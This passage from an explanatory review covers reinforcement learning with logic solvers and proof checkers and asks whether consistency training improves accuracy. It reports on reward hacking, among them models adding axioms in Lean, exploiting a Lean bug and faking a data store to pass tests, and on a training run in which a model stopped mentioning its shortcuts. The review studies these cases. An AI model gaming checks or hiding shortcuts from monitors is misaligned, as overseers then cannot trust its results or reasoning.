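The guarantee also makes a wrong rule more dangerous. Bortolotti and colleagues found that mistakes in the translated rules often had little effect on the final predictions, but a rule that is too strict can make a correct answer impossible. A network with "every bird flies" in its last layer could never output that a penguin is a bird and cannot fly, no matter how many penguins it trained on. With semantic loss, the same rule would only make that answer less likely, and enough examples of penguins could outweigh it.

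## Rewarding language models for reasoning that a checker accepts

Semantic loss needs the probability that an output obeys a rule, which is hard to calculate for long texts. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for text the model has already written. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a solver or proof checker scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring solutions more likely. Training doesn't need derivatives of the score, so the checker can be any program.

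### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Suppose a model has to decide whether a swallow has gills. The premises are that a swallow is a bird, no bird is a fish, every fish has gills, and no bird has gills. The shortest proof uses the first and last premises. Another solution goes like this:

1. A swallow is a bird and no bird is a fish, so a swallow is not a fish.
2. Every fish has gills and a swallow is not a fish, so a swallow has no gills.

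The conclusion is true, but step 2 is invalid. Tadpoles aren't fish either, but they have gills. A solver catches the error only if it checks step 2 against just the two statements the step cites. If it were given all the premises, it would accept the step, because the conclusion follows from the first and last premises.

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of scoring such solutions. Their answer reward is 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the correct format. Their step reward is 1 only if the answer is right and every step passes. It drops to 0.3 if the answer is right but a step fails, and to 0.1 if the answer is wrong. Training then compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

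advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four solutions: the short proof, two that contain the invalid step, and one with the wrong answer.

| Solution | Answer reward | Advantage | Step reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.68 |
| Right answer, invalid step (two solutions) | 1 | +0.58 | 0.3 | −0.37 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | −1.73 | 0.1 | −0.95 |

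Training makes a whole solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The answer reward therefore makes the invalid argument more likely, while the step reward makes it less likely. If every solution gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Invalid steps are common in solutions with right answers. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in such solutions, compared with 52.4% in solutions with wrong answers. Some of these steps may have failed the check because of errors in translating them into logic.

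### Letting the model consult a checker

Cao and colleagues trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to check their work as they go. After some ordinary reasoning, the model writes a short program, often one that calls a logic solver. An interpreter runs the program and returns the result to the model, which then continues reasoning. This can happen for up to four rounds. The researchers first trained the model on worked examples in this format, then used reinforcement learning on harder problems. The two stages used about 17,000 examples.

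The reward formula depends only on the format and the final answer, so a solution with a disproved step can still earn the full reward. The paper's abstract, however, describes the method as penalising faulty intermediate steps.

On six benchmarks of logic, mathematics and science, the 7B model averaged 51.9, against 47.0 for RLPR. The paper reports this 4.9-point lead as a relative margin of 10.4%. The 14B model averaged 58.6, against 51.3 for the next best model, a lead of 7.3 points, or 14.2% in relative terms. The best alternative 7B model was SimpleTIR, which runs Python code as it reasons. It averaged 49.4, only 2.5 points behind, and did much better on competition mathematics, scoring 41.0 against 20.8 for the paper's 7B model.

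Training on the same problems without the formal programs gave an average of only 37.0, so writing and running programs helped a great deal. Reinforcement learning contributed little of this gain, since the 7B model already averaged 49.8 after the imitation stage. Some of the benefit came from calculation rather than logical checking. The team at first required a verdict of "proved" or "disproved" after every step, and the models used a solver to confirm sums instead of working them out. Mathematics scores improved substantially when the team dropped this requirement.

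### Rewarding checked steps

A checker can reward individual steps only if it can read them. Chen and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-7B write a complete Lean proof alongside its reasoning. The model earned the full reward on only 13.77% of hard test problems and 4.35% of an even harder set. When a proof compiled, it was typically a single automatic command that had little to do with the written reasoning.

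Their method, PRoSFI, requires less of the model. The model lists its steps, giving for each one a conclusion as a formula, the statements the conclusion depends on, and the rule it used. A prover then handles the proof of each step. The team trained the model on 769 synthetic logic problems from the ProverQA collection, with every premise supplied both in English and as a formula.

| Reward | Right answers, hard | Sound reasoning, hard | Right answers, harder | Sound reasoning, harder |
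|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| Structured steps (PRoSFI) | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

The untrained model got 46.0% of the hard problems right, with sound reasoning in 9.0%. The answer reward therefore doubled accuracy, but most of the reasoning remained faulty. Every correct answer was either "true" or "false", so a bad argument often led to the right answer and earned the reward. In one case, the model concluded that a man had overcome a challenge because he faced adversity and kept going, although his success was not among the premises.

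The paper reports that asking for complete Lean proofs lowered both accuracy and soundness, but its figures show this only on the harder set. A language model scored soundness, and the researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand. They found the model slightly too strict on PRoSFI's output, so its scores probably don't exaggerate the improvement.

PRoSFI gives one score to the whole solution, so an invalid second step also counts against a valid first one. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) scores each command in a Lean proof separately and treats the first error as fatal, on the assumption that later commands can't repair the proof. PROOF-R1, which Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, also scores steps separately, and builds up the proof as it checks them:

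1. A solver tests whether each conclusion follows from the statements that the step cites. A step may cite only the premises and earlier conclusions that passed.
2. A second check tests whether the step correctly applies the rule it names.
3. The program works backwards from the answer to find the steps it depends on. Only these steps share in the reward for a right answer.

The last part discourages padding, because a valid but irrelevant step gets no credit for the answer. However, under the published formula, an invalid step still gets a share of the answer reward if the answer depends on it, so its low score as a step has to outweigh that share to discourage such steps.

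After training, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's steps that followed from the statements they cited rose only from 67.6% to 70.2%, but the share that also applied the named rule correctly rose from 18.9% to 41.2%. Training therefore improved how this model applied rules much more than it reduced invalid conclusions. GLM-Z1-9B, another open model, gained more. Its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 89.3%, and its share of correctly applied rules rose from 52.5% to 87.3%.

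The newer Qwen3-8B was already close to the maximum accuracy on ProverQA. Two methods that involve no training and call the model several times did slightly better than PROOF-R1. Training still improved the model's proofs, including on other datasets. On FOLIO, the share of valid steps rose from 64.5% to 82.6%, while accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 90.9%.

The accuracy figures for PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 can't be compared across the two papers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues that included PRoSFI, no method using Qwen2.5-7B exceeded 45% on hard ProverQA problems, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 93%.

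### Missing and contradictory premises

A model may also have to notice that its premises have changed. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) wrote logic problems from a single template and altered them in four ways: deleting a rule that the answer didn't need, deleting one that it did need, adding a contradictory fact, or rewording the rules without changing their meaning. When the facts contradict each other, the benchmark counts "false" as the correct answer to every question.

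Three small models without the new training solved every unaltered problem. They solved 25–30% of problems when a necessary rule was removed and none when the problem contained a contradictory fact. The zero is partly due to the scoring, because a model must answer every question in a problem correctly, and one that reasons as it did on the unaltered problem will wrongly answer "true" at least once.

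Training had four stages. The model imitated solutions that check the facts first, then learned to prefer solutions that stop at a contradiction. The third stage penalised it for treating equivalent wordings differently. In the last stage, it received a reward of +1 if its final answer matched the answer from a simple program that applies the rules, and −1 if it didn't.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, the third stage raised accuracy on reworded problems from 64% to 99% but cut accuracy on contradictory ones from 100% to 34%. The model had learned to ignore changes in the rules, including those that should change the answer. The symbolic reward restored accuracy on contradictory problems to 100%, but accuracy on reworded ones fell to 77%. For this model, the reward mostly reversed a loss caused by the third stage. The larger Qwen3-8B ended with 100% accuracy on both.

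The test problems share the training problems' template, so perfect scores on them are weak evidence of how well the model handles other kinds of text. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained in the same way improved from 34.1% to 89.4% on contradictions in ordinary English. But that test contained only contradictions, so a model that labeled every example a contradiction would have scored 100%.

Bao and colleagues argue that a model cannot exploit an exact symbolic reward. Such a reward removes errors in the judge's answers, but it scores only the model's final "true" or "false", so it can still reward a lucky guess or an invalid argument.

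#### "Not provable" is not "false"

The team also tested whether Lean could replace the simple program as the judge. They translated 187 questions into Lean, which confirmed 104 of the 105 answers that followed from the premises (99.0%) but only 30 of the other 82 (36.6%).

The simple program uses the closed-world reading, while Lean uses classical logic and accepts a "false" label only with a proof of the statement's negation. In classical logic, deleting a necessary rule leaves a statement undecided rather than refuted, so Lean confirmed none of the 20 "false" labels in the problems with such a deletion.

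Bao and colleagues therefore use Lean only for answers of "true" and keep the simple program for "false". This makes the rewards match the benchmark, but the model still learns to call undecided statements false. Rewarding a third answer, "unknown", would be better when information is incomplete.

### What a checker cannot see

A checker does not test whether the premises are true. A model can validly conclude that a swallow has gills from "a swallow is a fish" and "every fish has gills", and earn the full reward. Contradictory premises are worse, because the checker accepts any step that cites both sides of the contradiction. PROOF-R1 guarantees that a fully checked proof supports its answer, but explicitly assumes that the premises are consistent and that the formulas match the English.

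The solvers are much less of a concern. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 31,588 step checks with a second solver, the two solvers agreed on all 30,934 that reached a definite result. In the other 654, the model's output contained mistakes, such as formulas that the program couldn't read.

PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 avoid most of the translation problem by supplying the premises as formulas. When a model has to write the formulas itself, it may change the problem into one it can prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested this by having models translate a problem, locking the translation, and then asking for a proof. GPT-5 added axioms to the locked translation in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of these, it stated the conclusion as an axiom, which makes the proof trivial, though Lean still accepts it.

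Comparing the two versions exposes added axioms, but it doesn't catch a premise that the model mistranslated from the start, which was how DeepSeek-R1 tended to go wrong. The paper found no systematic gaming when the models wrote the translation and proof together. The models may therefore have added axioms because they were stuck, and the additions tended to follow failed attempts.

### How models exploit checkers

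*Reward hacking* means earning a higher reward without doing the intended task better. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports it in a task where the model has to find a rule that explains why trains are labelled "eastbound" or "westbound", such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the rule gave each train the right label. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passed the check without explaining the labels.

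Renaming the trains shows whether a model found a real rule or just listed the trains by name, because a real rule still works after the change and a list of old names does not. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained with rewards from checkers, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. GPT-5-mini produced 0 lists with low reasoning effort, 32 with medium and 84 with high.

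These models differ in many ways besides their training, so a controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model with different checkers. The copy trained with the original checker increasingly gave answers that passed that check but failed when the trains were renamed. The other copy, whose checker renamed the trains first, gave almost no such answers throughout training.

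#### Proving too little

Some systems ask the model to write a specification of what a program does, and a verifier proves that the program meets it. A specification for a sorting program could require only that the output is a list. The verifier would approve it, but the proof would not show that the list is sorted. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that during training with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the model earned rewards by writing weak specifications that were trivially true.

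*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) treats this as a loophole in any system where the model writes the specification, since a proof then shows only that the code meets the model's own specification. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of progress. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model's reward rose quickly during a run with about 200,000 calls to Dafny, but the paper cautions that the increase could reflect valid syntax or changes to the problem as well as better verification.

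#### A bug in Lean

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that a model with 7 billion parameters solved 13 university competition problems from the PutnamBench collection that a version with 671 billion had not. The paper presented this as "skill discovery" by reinforcement learning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs to a bug. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and normally warns that the result is incomplete, but a command called "apply?" could leave such a gap without the warning.

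Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, checked for this by having Lean list the axioms used in every proof that compiled. They ran the 7B model on 659 PutnamBench problems, both with ordinary sampling and with a search that uses Lean's verdicts to choose what to try next.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
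| Ordinary sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Ordinary sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were false. The guided search found more false proofs than ordinary sampling, but also more real ones. Two other provers produced no false proofs of this kind. The audit doesn't show how the model learned to produce such false proofs, though a checker with this bug would have rewarded them during training.

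Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and its community has released a stricter proof checker. Listing the axioms was enough to expose the bug because it was in the surrounding software rather than in the small core that checks each inference. Listing the axioms does not expose a weak or mistranslated statement, because nothing is missing from its proof.

#### Measuring the damage

Researchers rarely know how far a checker's score is from the score they would ideally give. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where they could calculate both scores. To explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request, a 4-billion-parameter model named the features responsible, such as the tool or the user's level of authorisation. There were only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program could work out exactly which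 features determined each decision.

A lenient checker tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to name more features than necessary, in one case eight when three were enough. By the end of training, its average score from the lenient checker was 0.940, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score raised the true score to 0.871.

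Rewarding only the decision failed differently. The model nearly always stated the decision correctly, so all its explanations earned the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The true score ended at 0.714.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these failures before training by giving each checker pairs of explanations of known quality. The lenient checker preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time, and the checker that looked only at the decision did no better than chance. Training with the lenient checker also led to a lower true score than exact training in all ten replications with other models and settings. The difference varied in size, and in three replications it was small enough to be due to chance.

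## Whether greater consistency brings greater accuracy

Engineers can measure a model's consistency without knowing the correct answers, which makes it a convenient target for training. Most users care more about accuracy, which hasn't always improved along with consistency. BeliefBank's solver raised both, but REFLEX made a model's beliefs more consistent and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

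### The arguments for and against

If the rules are correct, every conflict contains at least one false belief, so a program that withdrew one belief at random from a two-belief conflict would remove a false one at least half the time. It can do much better when each belief is linked to many others. Suppose a model has many true beliefs about swallows and one false one, that they are fish. The false belief conflicts with the true ones about feathers, wings and lungs, but those don't conflict with each other. Withdrawing the false belief therefore resolves every conflict with the fewest changes.

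However, a set of beliefs can be consistent and entirely false. Repairing an inconsistency can also overturn a lone true belief if enough misleading evidence contradicts it. For example, BeliefBank's solver concluded that a rat is a cat.

A small calculation shows when each argument applies. Take the statements that a swallow is a bird, that it has feathers, and that it belongs to the class Aves. For living animals, such statements are either all true or all false, so a program can resolve any disagreement by majority vote. If a model gets each one right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the vote is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. The improvement depends on four conditions:

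- Most of the beliefs must be true. If the model gets each statement right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers its accuracy to 35%.
- The errors must not be systematic. If the model always gets all three statements right or all three wrong, it never contradicts itself, and its accuracy stays at 80%.
- The rules must be correct. If a model rightly believes that a trout lays eggs and is not a bird, the false rule that only birds lay eggs forces it to give up a true belief.
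- Each belief needs enough links. With two statements, every disagreement is a tie, and choosing a side at random leaves accuracy at 80%. With nine, the vote is right 98% of the time.

The condition about systematic errors is probably the hardest to meet. Zheng and colleagues tested 26 models and found that those with more factual knowledge were more consistent in their wrong answers. The correlation was 0.64 with four worked examples in the prompt, compared with 0.41 for consistency in right answers. The errors that remain in a more knowledgeable model may therefore be the ones that repeated questioning is least likely to expose.

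### Checking forecasts before the answer is known

We can't grade a forecast about 2028 until the outcome is known, but we can check now whether it is consistent with related forecasts. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for tasks where people can't judge the answers directly. They found that GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

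*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures different kinds of inconsistency on one scale, by how much money a trader could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" a probability of 0.5. If these were prices for tickets that pay $1 when the statement comes true, a trader could sell one of each for a total of $1.20 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happened.

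In the paper's imaginary market, prices move as the trader buys and sells, which limits the profit. Moving the price of a statement from *q* to *p* earns ln(*p*/*q*) if the statement turns out true and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it turns out false. The trader moves A to *p* and "not A" to 1 − *p*, and earns:

- ln(*p*/0.7) + ln(*p*/0.5) if A happens;
- ln((1 − *p*)/0.3) + ln((1 − *p*)/0.5) if it doesn't.

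The trader is guaranteed only the smaller of the two amounts, which is largest when they are equal. At *p* = 0.604, both are 0.043. This guaranteed profit is called the *arbitrage measure*. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failed check. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1, score about 0.01. An error of the same size scores higher when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also off by 0.1, but they score 0.057.

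#### How well consistency tracks accuracy

The team applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, and compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly inconsistency, by the arbitrage measure, correlated with a worse Brier score.

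| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the check on negation gave contradictory results. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so the combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. The correlations between consistency and accuracy also come from comparing different forecasters, so they suggest that better forecasters tend to be more consistent, but they don't show that making a forecaster more consistent will make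 it more accurate.

The two measures also weigh mistakes differently. The arbitrage measure is most sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1, while skill at forecasting rare events does little to improve the Brier score, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows. In its example, half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who always gives those percentages averages 0.149. Perfectly predicting the outcomes of the 5% events would improve that only to 0.125.

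### Making forecasts consistent

Paleka and colleagues also tried using the trader's prices as corrected forecasts. For the pair above, the program would replace 0.7 with 0.604. They applied this to GPT-4o mini with three of the checks, in some versions repeating the correction up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they didn't reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

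A forecaster can also pass many checks without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the check on negation. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives a similar case for questions with three possible answers, where a system that assigns 1/3 to each answer and 2/3 to its negation passes every check in the paper.

The lack of improvement is surprising at first, because for probabilities there is a mathematical guarantee in favour of consistency. An example from Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, helps to explain it. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. That is impossible, since every win by 5% is also a win by 1%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% and 45%. Adding up the squared errors on both questions gives:

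| Result | Original forecasts | Corrected forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate doesn't win by 1% | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The corrected pair does better whatever happens. This holds whenever the rules are correct, because moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set brings them, as a group, closer to every outcome the rules allow. But the guarantee applies only to the total, so an individual forecast can get worse. Yuan and colleagues point out that if the true probabilities were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse. The second forecast improves by more than the first worsens, but that doesn't help someone who only wanted to know about the first. The guaranteed gain can also be tiny, as it is in two of the three rows.

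#### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues tested a way to decide which forecast to change. GPT-5.1 with web search made the original forecasts, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each original question: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series in which each event implies the next. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts in a group and the reasoning behind them, and produce new forecasts. The training loss gave about equal weight to accuracy on past questions, consistency, and staying close to the original forecasts.

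The test used 1,587 questions published after the smaller model's release. The table shows changes from the original forecasts, with inconsistency measured on the series of nested events.

| Method | Brier score | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −53% |
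| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |

Two methods removed every inconsistency, and one of them made the forecasts worse. The trained model left some inconsistencies but was the most accurate. When the team withheld the reasoning from it, its gain shrank to 2.7%, about the same as the gain from moving to the nearest consistent forecasts. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing the evidence behind the forecasts, and the contradictions were useful mainly because they brought related evidence together. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question, which uses no rules, achieved about 70% of the trained model's gain.

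#### Which of two conflicting answers to trust

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) examines individual answers from seven current models. A typical problem describes a news source's track record. In separate conversations, the model estimates how likely a claim is to be true, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful and if it isn't. Suppose the model puts the chance that the source is careful at 70%, and the chance that the claim is true at 90% if the source is careful and 40% if it isn't. The claim should then have a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. A direct answer of 0.6 would contradict the model's other answers.

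In every model, larger contradictions came with larger errors. When the direct and calculated answers differed by more than 0.5 in log odds, as probabilities of 0.6 and 0.75 do, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the two nearly agreed, depending on the model. Part of this link is unavoidable, because two different answers can't both be right, but a contradiction can still mark an unreliable answer before anyone knows the truth.

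A contradiction between a model's direct and calculated answers doesn't show which one to keep. In large conflicts, Gemini 3.8 Flash's calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. Always using the calculated answer would therefore tend to help Gemini 3.8 Flash and harm the other two.

Greater consistency can do little to improve the accuracy of the most consistent models. GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers differed by only 0.08 on average, but its direct answers were 0.34 from the truth. Replacing the direct answer with the other one could reduce that error by at most 0.08. Some of the remaining error comes from the problems themselves, many of which described the evidence with words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

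### The danger of training against a detector

Engineers can also train a model to avoid contradictions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. But training can reduce the number of contradictions found either by removing the underlying faults or by making them harder to detect.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of open faults but only 20% of concealed ones. A model with 100 open faults sets off 90 alarms. If further training turns them all into concealed faults, the model sets off 20 alarms, which looks like a 78% improvement although every fault remains. The detector is also less useful, because it now misses most of the faults it used to catch.

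*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a program that stores and retrieves data. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the data. The test values were predictable, so the new program generated them again when they were requested. The paper adds that even a formal proof covers only the written requirements and the assumed conditions of use.

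Google accidentally trained a model against a detector. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on the incident. In a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts in that reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If that means the model took 26% more shortcuts, the number it left unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

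This detector looked for shortcuts rather than contradictions, and it was not a logical reasoner. A solver makes fewer mistakes about what follows from a set of statements, but it can check only the statements it receives. A model that is penalised for calling a swallow both a bird and a fish could stop making one of those claims in the statements the solver checks and continue to rely on it elsewhere. When Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 on negation, the model learned the rule only for particular answer words, which is a similar result but involved no concealment.

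### Keeping some checks out of training

One remedy is to train with some checks and reserve others for measurement. If inconsistency drops by the same amount on both sets, the model has probably become more consistent in general, but if it drops only on the training checks, the model has just learned to pass them.

Google's report includes a partial test of this. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The result supports leaving the reasoning out of training if engineers want to use it as evidence, but it doesn't show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

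The forecasting experiment by Paleka and colleagues is a more direct test for logical rules, although it corrected a model's answers without training the model. Results did not reliably improve on the checks that the program had not used, so the gain was narrow. Yuan and colleagues tested their model on new questions, but their main results measure the same three kinds of relation that the training loss penalised, so they don't show whether the model also became more consistent in other ways.

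Reserved checks have to be independent of the ones used in training. If engineers train a model on "every fish has gills" and "no bird has gills", reserving "no bird is a fish" adds little, because it follows from the other two. Krentsel and colleagues make a related point about software, that adding reviewers doesn't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. Reserved checks also become less useful when they are used to choose between models. A team that trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score on the reserved checks has, in effect, started training on them. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary write new checks that the model is likely to fail, but they didn't test this.

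Beliefs that are all false in compatible ways will pass even a fresh consistency check, so some of the reserved checks need to compare answers with facts about the world. Forecasts can be checked this way once the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that will be settled by the end of 2028. Researchers will then be able to compare each model's consistency with the accuracy of its forecasts.
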